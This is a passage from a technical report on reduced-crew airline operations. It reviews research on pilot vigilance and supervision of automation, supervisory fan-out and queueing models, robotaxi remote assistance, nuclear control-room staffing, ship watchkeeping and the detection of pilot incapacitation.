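| Approach, thinking about the flight soon afterwards | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Approach, thinking about something else soon afterwards | 12 of 13 (92%) |

The two phases gave opposite results because the work was spaced differently. During the arrival, each altitude followed directly on the last, but during the approach the crew had to wait between instructions, and pilots had 32 of their 38 off-task thoughts during those waits. They seemed to let their minds wander when they thought it was safe. A pilot in cruise cannot tell when it is safe, because a failure can happen at any time.

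Performance did not decline over the segment, unlike in laboratory studies of vigilance. Other duties interrupted the monitoring every few minutes, so the pilots never had a long uninterrupted watch. Mind wandering was common from the start rather than building up gradually, perhaps because experienced pilots already knew how rarely they would need to act. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 36% of their answers overall, with 10% when they were talking or operating equipment and 43% when they were not.

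Responsibility also appeared to affect how often pilots' minds wandered. With the highest level of automation, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring had similar amounts of free time, but the pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as pilot flying and 41% as pilot monitoring. A lone pilot is responsible for everything, so the lower figure may be the better guide to single-pilot operations, though it is still about a fifth of the time.

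The 25% miss rate for callouts does not show how often pilots would miss an emergency, and in some of the missed cases the pilot may have known the altitude but not said it. The rate could also be higher on an ordinary flight, because the pilots knew that researchers were watching them and the regular questions may have kept them more alert than usual.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers produced results more favorable to automation. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly an arrival into New York and choose how much automation to use. With more automation, pilots spent less time on the immediate task (27% of answers, compared with 50% with less automation) and more time thinking ahead about the flight (56% compared with 29%). Unrelated thoughts were about equally common with more automation (18%) and less (21%). They depended more on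 how well the flight was going. Pilots reported them 21% of the time when it was going to plan and 7% when they were about to miss a required altitude or speed.

Automation gave pilots time to plan, as its designers intended. But cruise usually goes as expected, and pilots have much less to think ahead about then than on the way into New York.

### Looking without understanding

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight with several difficult automation events. The pilots checked basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the displays that show what the automation is doing. They often did not verify a mode they had selected or notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Some looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant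 for the aircraft.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this study as evidence that looking at a display does not guarantee understanding it. A pilot can also know something without having looked at the display that provides it. The paper recommends combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots report and how they move the controls.

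Researchers know less about how two pilots monitor together. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, points out that most studies have followed one pilot, usually the pilot flying. He collected eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews to help fill that gap. The gap matters for equivalence because an applicant has to compare the lone pilot with a crew of two, whose monitoring is also imperfect. In the 2013 crash of an Asiana Boeing 777 at San Francisco, for example, more than two pilots were in the cockpit, and none noticed in time that the aircraft had become too slow.

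### Taking over after a failure

The 16 pilots in the callout experiment also flew with parts of the automation switched off and with failed instruments. Their hand flying was mostly intact, but their mental flying skills had declined. When they used older navigation equipment and had to keep track of the route themselves, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

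The researchers also disabled the alerts that normally signal an instrument failure. When the altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When blocked sensors made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session tended to have more stall warnings, although a correlation among 16 people does not show which caused which.

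This setup is unusually close to flying alone, because the pilot in the other seat carried out requests but offered no suggestions. Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong, but they then had trouble diagnosing the problem and cross-checking, where a real colleague might have helped.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for a general pattern in 18 experiments. As automation did more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The losses were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, which is around level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Johnson (2025) still describes this trade-off as a clear finding of the research.

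For a reduced crew, the result supports using automation that points out a problem rather than automation that decides how to solve it, as long as the pilot has time to think. It doesn't show what to do when the pilot has no time. An automatic decision may then be worth the loss of awareness, but the pilot will be less able to check the decision.

### Drivers who supervise automation

Cars provide evidence that aviation lacks, because many ordinary people now supervise driving automation alone. The best-known failure killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if needed. Morris, Maddalon and Miner report in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* that she had spent 36% of the drive watching a television show on her phone. Crash investigators concluded that she could probably have avoided the collision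 if she had been paying attention. They also criticised Uber for failing to address automation complacency among its operators.

Morris and colleagues at NASA suggest that the operator treated the automation as a kind of insurance, relying on it to handle the risk because the car had driven well and rarely needed her to intervene. We can't tell this explanation apart from boredom or ordinary complacency on the evidence of one crash. Their stronger, practical point is that people have some ability to spot an untrustworthy person but little preparation for spotting an untrustworthy machine, and telling them to pay attention doesn't give them that ability.

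Other driving research is less one-sided. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) compared cars that only control speed and distance with cars that also steer. Both kinds of automation could improve drivers' awareness of their surroundings if the drivers had a reason to look for things. Awareness got worse when drivers took up other tasks, and drivers of the more automated cars had more opportunity to do so. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe later findings as mixed. For example, some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not.

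Phone use in the Uber car is a poor analogy for how airline pilots behave, because pilots are trained professionals working under strict rules. But monitoring is harder for pilots in one respect. A driver who looks up sees at once whether the car is in its lane, while a pilot in cruise has to interpret instruments to discover that something is going wrong.

### Why a human backup is not an independent layer

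Safety engineers like to have several layers of protection, so that one catches what another lets through. If the layers are independent, the engineers can multiply their failure rates. With automation and a person who monitors it, the calculation is:

missed failures per hour = F × M

F is the number of automation failures per hour that only the person can catch, and M is the chance that the person misses one. Multiplying F by M always gives the expected number of missed failures per hour, but M can change when F changes. The following figures are invented to show the effect.

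| Automation failures per million hours | Chance of a miss | Missed failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 |

The first row is the starting point. If the automation becomes ten times as reliable and the person's monitoring is unaffected, the risk falls tenfold, as in the second row. If the miss rate also rises from 0.1 to 0.5 because the person has stopped expecting failures, the risk falls only to half its starting level. In the fourth row, the person misses every failure, and the risk is the same as in the first row despite the better automation.

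More reliable automation still reduces risk as long as failures fall by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. A modest improvement is dangerous if it makes people much less watchful. In the last row, the automation fails half as often as at the start, but people miss more than twice as many failures.

M can also rise because conditions that the automation can't handle often make the person's job harder too, as ice did on Air France 447.

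An applicant therefore can't measure M on one system and use it for a more reliable one. Measuring M in a simulator is also awkward, since pilots who face a failure every 20 minutes soon learn to expect the next. A fairer test gives each pilot one unexpected failure after a long quiet period. To show with 95% confidence that pilots miss no more than 10% of such failures, 29 pilots would have to take the test without a miss, or about 300 for a limit of 1%. Both figures apply to one kind of failure, so testing every kind this way would be impractical.

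### What improves monitoring

Giving pilots something to do keeps their minds on the flight, but the task has to involve what they are supposed to monitor. In the callout experiment, pilots who were busy with another task had fewer wandering thoughts but made only 42% of the callouts that came due at that moment. Even a relevant task may not be enough, since Bainbridge noted that people can write instrument readings in a log without noticing what the numbers are.

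A better-tested idea is adaptive allocation, in which an automated task goes back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation much like the 1993 one. Midway through the experiment, some participants had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In one group everyone did this, and in another only those who had monitored poorly did. Both groups then detected more automation failures than before. An airline could try something similar in cruise, for instance by having the lone pilot periodically work out the fuel situation or the best diversion airport and compare the answer with the computer's. The laboratory gain may not carry over to a two-hour solo segment.

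Failures planted in training can also make people more careful. In a 2008 German experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Planting failures in actual flights would be a worse idea. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often, and a pilot might react to a false fault in a way that creates a real danger.

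Training can instead teach monitoring as a skill. An applicant who relies on such training would need measurements from before and after it. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021) used this design in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* for training in how pilots make sense of the flight path. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots might learn to confine mind wandering to safer moments, much as they learn to manage fatigue. That would be more useful on approach than in cruise, because nobody knows which moments in cruise are safe.

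Eye tracking is better evidence that a pilot is inattentive than that a pilot is aware. Cameras that track the eyes can detect a pilot who is asleep or looking at a phone. Uber had nothing in place to keep its operators from growing complacent, and such a camera could at least have raised an alarm. But it would not detect a pilot who is looking at a display while thinking about something else, and it would also have missed the pilots in the 2007 study who looked at the mode display without understanding it.

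Alerts are the most promising countermeasure, because they replace watching with responding. Their value depends mostly on how many failures they cover. If C is the share of failures that trigger an alert, A is the chance of missing a failure with an alert, and S is the chance of missing a silent one, then:

M = C × A + (1 − C) × S

Suppose, again with invented figures, that alerts cover 95% of failures, and that pilots miss 1% of the failures with an alert and 50% of the silent ones. Pilots would then miss about 3.5% of all failures, far below the 50% for silent failures alone. Almost three quarters of the missed failures would be silent, although only one failure in 20 is silent. Raising alert coverage to 99% would cut the overall miss rate to about 1.5%. Making the existing alerts harder to miss would reduce it much less.

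Bainbridge cautioned that too many flashing red lights confuse people, and they learn to ignore alarms after false ones. The alert system itself can also fail unnoticed, and she accepted that some systems would need "alarms on alarms". An applicant would at least have to show that a fault in the automation could not also disable the alert meant to report it.

### Whether the findings apply to airline flying

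In many of the experiments, people who were not pilots performed simplified tasks for an hour or two. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should draw design principles from observing complex work. In later experiments with professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator, they did not find the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues describe.

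That is the best evidence here that people can still monitor well under extensive automation, and an applicant should be wary of applying the general trade-off to a particular cockpit. It applies less well to a lone pilot, because nuclear operators work in crews and have elaborate alarm systems. The objection also does little to weaken the callout and eye-tracking studies, in which experienced airline pilots flew realistic simulators of their own aircraft and still missed a good deal.

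The other objection is that fatal accident rates fell as airliners became more automated. This could happen even if automation made pilots dangerously poor monitors. In the calculation above, the overall risk falls whenever failures decline faster than misses rise. Flight envelope protection and better alerts also prevent accidents without relying on anyone's vigilance. The accident record also comes from two-pilot crews, so it is not direct evidence about reduced crews.

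Accident statistics cited against automation need the same care. *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior* links improper monitoring to 80% of major US aircraft accidents between 1978 and 1990. But the review behind such figures covered only accidents that involved the flight crew, so the share of all major accidents must be lower.

A broader criticism is that this research treats people mainly as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variability in how people work is an asset, and that few of the usual human-factors remedies would succeed without it. This fits the evidence that pilots often have to improvise when equipment malfunctions. It is a good reason to keep a person in the cockpit, but it doesn't make that person quicker to notice a silent failure.

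### One pilot in cruise

The evidence supports giving a lone, alert pilot credit for responding to a clear warning, provided there is time to understand the situation. It doesn't support credit for continuous monitoring over a solo segment of two hours or more. None of the experiments above tested a rare, silent failure after that long alone. Nearly all the ways a solo cruise differs from those experiments make the pilot's task harder. The segment is longer, failures are rarer, no researcher asks questions every two minutes, and no colleague is awake nearby. The main exception is that a lone pilot in cruise has fewer distractions than a pilot on approach. Fatigue would make the task harder still, and the eMCO simulator trials found a lot of it.

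It is less certain how much worse one pilot would be than two. If each pilot misses 25% of what they should notice, as in the callout experiment, and their lapses are independent, two pilots will both miss about 6%. If their lapses always coincide, they will both miss 25%, the same as one pilot. Removing the second pilot could therefore leave the number of missed failures unchanged or raise it as much as fourfold. The real figure depends on how often the same problem distracts both pilots, as it did the crew over the Everglades, and on how often one pilot keeps the other alert.

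An applicant can make that uncertainty matter less. The hazard analysis should identify every failure in cruise that only a watching pilot would catch. For each one, the designers can add an alert that does not depend on the failed system, or show that the aircraft stays safe even if nobody notices. Where they can do neither, the safety assessment should use a miss rate nearer to one half than to one in a hundred, unless tests with realistic surprises justify a lower one.

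## Deciding how much one person may supervise

A lone pilot in cruise must track the flight path, fuel, weather, radio and aircraft systems, and a ground operator might have to support several flights. If people already miss things when they monitor one automated system, an applicant needs to limit how much each person supervises and test that limit. Robotics researchers have a formula that gives a rough upper bound. Nuclear plants, robotaxis, drones and ships are examples of what regulators have accepted in practice.

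### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on how long a robot can manage without attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write it as:

machines per person = NT / IT + 1

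Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level, including the time to understand the problem and choose a solution.

Suppose a delivery drone can fly for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute of an operator's time. While the first drone flies by itself, the operator can attend to nine others, so the fan-out is 10.

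The formula assumes that the machines are identical. The functions in a cockpit are not, but an analyst can add up the share of the pilot's time that each one takes:

share of time = IT / (IT + NT)

Each drone in the example takes a tenth of the operator's time, so ten drones would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator should supervise no more than seven drones.

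### Adding waiting time

The basic formula also assumes that the person attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. In reality a machine may have to wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

machines per person = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

For the drones above, the limit falls quickly.

| Average waiting time | Drones per operator |
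|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 7 |
| 2 minutes | 4 |
| 8 minutes | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets. Each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant had one of four levels of computer support. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

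Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when their operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. In the busier session, including all the waiting times lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the most automated version and by as much as 67% with less automation.

One of the computer aids highlighted periods when the operator would soon be busy and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected their four drones and could not control them effectively. A lone pilot with a good planning tool could make the same mistake.

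With only three people at each level of support, the exact percentages are unreliable. But the main cause of delay is plausible and matters for a lone pilot. Faster tools shorten the interaction time but don't help until someone notices the problem.

### Measuring the limit

Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to measure fan-out. Researchers can add machines until the team's performance stops improving, which takes many trials, or they can give a person more machines than anyone could handle and count how many are working effectively on average. Both methods are a poor basis for a safety limit because they measure productivity, and a team might deliver the most parcels with ten drones while still losing a drone every week.

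Neglect time is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could make progress by themselves. The results were much too high, because users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for trouble or didn't trust it. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since a person has to decide which one needs help and then recall what it was doing. An applicant who measures interaction time with one aircraft would therefore underestimate it for five.

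*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) concludes that the older models are too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. However, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the standard estimate. That study used mathematics and simulation to examine the variability of the times and the order in which a person handles the robots. Better scheduling can shorten a queue, so the two results are compatible if the older models are too optimistic mainly because they ignore human lapses.

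### Why averages mislead

Even a person who notices every request will build up a queue. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, as standard queueing theory assumes, the average wait for one operator is:

average wait = IT × U / (1 − U)

U is the share of time that the operator is busy. If each request takes one minute on average, the average wait is one minute when U is 50%, nine minutes at 90%, and 19 minutes at 95%. Waits are shorter when a team shares its requests, because somebody is usually free.

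All of this assumes that machines need help independently of one another. Suppose 70 operators receive 700 requests in an hour, and each takes 30 seconds. If the requests are spread evenly, the operators are busy about 8% of the time and nobody waits. If all 700 arrive at once, the hourly average is the same, but the last ones wait nearly five minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights at major intersections. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

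Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed responses, so that some cars added to the congestion. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service in the area, had the cars pull over and returned them to its depots in batches.

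Waymo introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a large one, the same cautious rule overloaded the staff who handled them. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A fan-out calculation that treats each car as independent does not account for this either.

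Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests to remote staff during the next power cut, but not during an event that nobody has anticipated. A company therefore also needs a plan for what its vehicles do when nobody answers their requests.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

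Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. If the whole fleet were on the road, agents could spend at most 1.4 minutes per hour on each vehicle, on average.

This is only an upper limit, because outsiders don't know how often the cars need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies for that figure and all of them refused, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). May Mobility replied that such numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. That may be true, but nobody can judge whether a staffing ratio is safe without knowing how often the cars request help and how long each request takes.

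The senator's report also says that no federal standards govern remote assistance. The ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles is therefore a company's choice, and an applicant in aviation cannot cite it as one that a regulator has approved. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the paper on the drone experiment, sees the San Francisco episode as a reason to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

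The companies' safety argument depends less on specialists answering quickly than on vehicles staying safe without a quick answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck must remain safe even if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. The senator's staff object that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help. The San Francisco videos support the objection, although a car stopped in a city street is usually in much less danger than an aircraft without a pilot.

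A test of staffing levels should measure mistakes as well as delays, because a fast answer can be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject suggestions, but this one did not.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

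The best-documented approval of a smaller crew comes from nuclear power. American rules require a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor. NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from a single control room, so it would have needed up to 12 operators at the controls. The company first proposed six licensed operators per shift, then three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the three-operator plan as a basis for future plants to request exemptions from the staffing rules, and NuScale (2021) published the plan with the NRC's evaluation.

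NuScale tested the three-person crew in a simulator of the full control room. Two crews went through three scenarios that the designers had made as demanding as they could:

- an accident that damaged a reactor core whatever the crew did;
- a severe event on one module, with further problems on another;
- an event that affected every module at once.

A test like the last scenario would have exposed the problem in San Francisco. The NRC also checked that the simulator matched the design and that the crews had not seen the scenarios. The crews' 30 hours of simulator training had included only three of the 20 test events.

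The crews completed every task except an administrative one, which they put aside to deal with a fault. Average workload ranged from 10 to 28 on a 100-point scale, depending on the position. The highest single score was 80, from a supervisor in a scenario where the crew could not prevent core damage. On average, operators correctly answered 97% of the questions about the plant's state.

These results are weak statistical evidence, since even six runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 40%. The NRC could accept so few runs because the plant's safety hardly depends on the operators. The safety analysis does not rely on operator action in any accident that the plant must be designed to withstand. In rarer accidents, only two operator actions are important, and one person can do either from the control room. The approval applies only to plants that keep these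 features.

The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reached the same conclusion. Their *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) notes that operators would not need to intervene for 72 hours after such an accident and can easily shut down a module and leave it to cool by itself.

The plan also removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer who gave the crew an independent assessment during an accident. The NRC had introduced this role after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. NuScale found that most of the advisor's 32 tasks duplicated the supervisor's. It gave the rest to other crew members and relied on a second senior operator for independent advice. The committee accepted this but recommended extra engineering expertise on shift during the first start-up and until operators had gained experience with several modules. It also warned that operators could become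 over-confident in the computer interface, and asked for drills in which the interface fails partially and confusingly.

The task-by-task review, the scenarios that affect everything at once, the conditions on the approval and the additional staff at the start are all good models for an eMCO applicant. But even the smaller crew always has at least two licensed operators in the control room, whereas the cockpit has only one pilot during a solo segment.

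The NRC's general rules now distinguish between plants that need operators and plants that don't. The agency's new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie explains that a "self-reliant-mitigation" plant meets the safety criteria without depending on human action to limit an accident. Such a plant can use operators with a general licence instead of individually licensed ones. Even these plants must be designed so that operators can start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work, according to the regulations in the eCFR.

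### Drones and autonomous ships

American rules for small drones normally forbid one person to fly more than one at a time. Companies can ask the FAA for a waiver, and Neogi and colleagues report that the agency has approved some operations with several drones per pilot, case by case. They expect regulators to move gradually from low-risk operations to riskier ones. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which would shift some responsibility from individual pilots to the company.

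A waiver for small drones is weak evidence for airliners, since a small drone carries nobody and does limited damage if it crashes. The method still applies, which is to start where a failure would do little harm and use the experience to justify the next step.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, has been writing a code for ships that operate with few or no people aboard. Its 2025 timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026, then a period of gathering experience, and a mandatory code that would take effect in January 2032. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every such ship must have a human master with the means to intervene, though the master could be ashore. Drafts of the code require designers to define fallback states, which the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its planned limits. The code sets goals rather than a fixed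 number of ships per person, so each operator has to justify its own staffing.

### Alone on the bridge

Officers on merchant ships have also long kept watch alone, often at night with the autopilot on. In 2004, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch published a study of bridge watchkeeping in several dozen collisions, groundings and near misses between 1994 and 2003. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. A third of all the night-time accidents involved a lone watchkeeper, and two thirds of the ships in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout.

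The study did not compare these figures with the number of uneventful hours that lone officers spent on watch, so they don't show how much more dangerous it is to keep watch alone, but they do show how the danger arises. Many of the ships had only two officers, the master and the mate, to share the watches, and both became exhausted as a result. International rules allowed an officer to be the only lookout in daylight but not at night. Officially, these ships had a lookout as well as the officer, but the lookout was often doing other work or resting.

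The IMO later made watch alarms compulsory, beginning with new ships in July 2011. The officer has to reset the alarm every three to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't respond to a flashing light, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds. If there is still no response, it sounds 15 seconds later in the cabin of the master or another officer, and then wakes more of the crew.

A ship's watch alarm brings help when the officer falls asleep, but only if it is on. In February 2015, the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways ran aground at full speed on the Scottish coast. The officer on watch was alone and had been drinking, and nobody had switched on the alarm. An eMCO aircraft would need an alarm that the lone pilot cannot leave switched off. Even then, a pilot who presses a button every few minutes is awake but may not be checking the flight path.

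### Whether the machine can stop and wait

These examples differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Machine | Safest state it can reach without help | How long it can stay there |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale reactor | Shut down and cooling by itself | At least 72 hours |
| Road vehicle | Parked, or stopped in its lane | Until someone moves it, though it may block traffic |
| Small drone | On the ground, or hovering | Indefinitely on the ground, minutes in the air |
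| Ship | Stopped or at anchor | Often days in open water, much less near rocks |
| Airliner | Flying a holding pattern | Until fuel runs low, and only if the fault allows it |

The same queue can therefore be harmless for one machine and deadly for another. Under the assumptions of the queueing formula above, the chance that a request waits longer than a time t is:

P(wait > t) = U × e^(−(1 − U) × t / IT)

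If an operator is busy half the time with requests that last one minute on average, about one request in 24 waits more than five minutes, but only about one in 6.5 million waits more than 30 minutes. This workload would be adequate for machines that can safely wait 30 minutes but dangerous for those that can wait only five.

Some problems in an airliner leave too little time to get help from the ground. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot without an oxygen mask can think clearly for less than a minute. Either the pilot or the automation has to act at once, however few aircraft each person on the ground supervises. Other problems, such as a sick passenger or a closed destination airport, leave time to consult someone. An applicant should sort the cruise scenarios by the time available and give a remote or resting person credit only for those that leave enough time for that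 person to help.

Several problems can also occur at once in a cockpit. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged wiring and several other systems. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the resulting alerts and their procedures. Five pilots happened to be on the flight deck because two were there to carry out checks. The aircraft landed safely. An eMCO flight would still have had both pilots on the flight deck that soon after take-off, but a similar failure in cruise could leave one pilot to handle all the alerts until the other was awake and ready to help.

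The limit on what a lone pilot supervises should be based on the worst group of alerts that one fault can produce, not on the average workload in cruise. Designers can reduce the number of alerts the pilot faces at once by grouping those with the same cause and showing first the few that need action within minutes. The simulator test should then measure whether the pilot handles the urgent alerts in time.

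The same analysis applies to ground support for airliners. A storm that closes a large airport could force dozens of flights to divert within the same half hour, and a failed data link could cut all of them off from the ground at once. If each flight in trouble needs an operator's full attention, the airline needs either an operator for every flight that one cause could affect or aircraft that can manage safely without one. Hiring enough operators for the worst storm would cost much of what the smaller crews save, so applicants will probably rely on the aircraft.

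## Providing for a pilot who is ill, asleep or absent

Limiting the alerts a lone pilot must handle does not help if the pilot is unconscious. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 carrying 205 people flew over Spain for about ten minutes with no functioning pilot at the controls. The captain had gone to the toilet, and the co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the cockpit door closed. CIAIAC's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2025), from the Spanish accident investigation, gives the sequence of events to the second.

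| Time since the seizure began | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | The co-pilot involuntarily switches off one of the flight control computers |
| 13 seconds | He presses the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons, which triggers a warning |
| 2 min 45 s | A controller starts calling the aircraft, three times in all, and gets no reply |
| 7 min 21 s | The captain returns and enters the normal door code, without success |
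| 8 min 41 s | The cabin crew call the cockpit and get no reply |
| 9 min 46 s | The captain enters the emergency code |
| 9 min 58 s | The captain gets in, after the co-pilot opens the door from inside |

The autopilot stayed on and corrected the roll and slight turn that the pedal had caused. Disconnecting it with the pedal takes about 450 to 500 newtons, so the co-pilot may have come close to disconnecting it. CIAIAC found three other European cases in which a pilot suddenly fell ill and moved the controls involuntarily, and in two of them the autopilot disconnected. Each time, the other pilot was present and took over at once.

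The flight did not answer the controller's calls, which could have raised the alarm. But 40 seconds later another Lufthansa flight called the next control sector, and the controller mistook it for the one that had not answered. The captain eventually diverted to Madrid and landed safely. The co-pilot had passed a medical examination nine months earlier. Doctors at the Spanish aviation authority said an examination could not have detected his condition before he had symptoms.

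The same thing could happen to the lone pilot on an eMCO flight, in harder circumstances. The Lufthansa captain was awake, only a few steps away and had meant to return within minutes, whereas a resting pilot could be asleep for another two hours.

### How long the aircraft must fly unattended

An eMCO flight would have to get through four steps if the lone pilot collapsed.

| Step | Time needed |
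|---|---|
| Detect the incapacitation | About 90 seconds for a colleague in the next seat, up to 15 minutes for cabin crew who visit at that interval |
| Wake the resting pilot and get them to the cockpit | Up to several minutes |
| Hand over to a pilot who is fully awake | Up to 35 minutes after waking |
| Keep the aircraft safe | Throughout the other three steps |

If the problem is detected as quickly as a colleague would notice it, and the resting pilot needs three minutes to reach the cockpit, the aircraft may be without a fully alert pilot for about 40 minutes. If cabin visits are the only means of detection, this could rise to more than 50 minutes. In practice, the resting pilot would probably take control sooner and fly while still groggy.

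### Detecting the incapacitation

In a 1971 simulator study by Harper and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. The Dutch and German aerospace centres conclude in their final eMCO report for EASA that a detection system should perform about as well as those pilots. Pilots have a rule that they should suspect incapacitation if a colleague twice fails to respond properly to something they say, or fails once while the aircraft is departing significantly from its normal flight profile.

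In *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, written for EASA, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) reviewed the possible replacement methods for detecting incapacitation and found that no single method detects every kind.

Cameras can measure how much of the time a pilot's eyelids are closed, without touching the pilot. Sunglasses, changing light, droopy eyelids or a turned head can all disturb the measurement. Sensors on the body can record the heartbeat or brain activity, but movement and electromagnetic interference distort their signals. Pilots may also refuse to wear the sensors, and European privacy law may prohibit them. Setting any such system to avoid false warnings makes it slower, so a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before it reacts.

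Another approach is to monitor the pilot's use of the controls. Boeing has a crew alertness monitor that displays a message if nobody has operated certain switches for a set time. Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s, but a trial with 28 pilots on 28 flights showed that control inputs alone were not a reliable sign of fatigue. A monitor that accepts any input as evidence of an active pilot could also have failed in the Lufthansa case, because the convulsing co-pilot operated several switches. A system that checks whether inputs make sense might have raised the alarm within 13 seconds, because no healthy pilot would switch off a flight control computer and stamp on the rudder in calm cruise. But it would not detect a pilot who simply slumped in the seat.

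A response prompt, like the watch alarm on a ship, asks the pilot to press a button at intervals. Incapacitation can begin at any moment between two prompts, so on average:

detection delay = interval between prompts / 2 + time allowed for an answer

If pilots had 30 seconds to answer each prompt, matching the 90-second benchmark would require a prompt every two minutes, or 75 in a 150-minute solo segment. Railways have long used such devices. Roelen and colleagues report that drivers have developed muscle and joint problems from the repeated movement, and that some respond automatically without being alert. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the driver's foot pedal stayed pressed after he was incapacitated.

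Cabin crew could check on the pilot. A visit every 15 minutes gives an average delay of 7.5 minutes, five times the benchmark. The aerospace centres expect such visits to reveal a collapse but not necessarily a pilot who is confused. Asking the pilot a list of questions might help at first, but the answers would become routine if the questions were the same each time.

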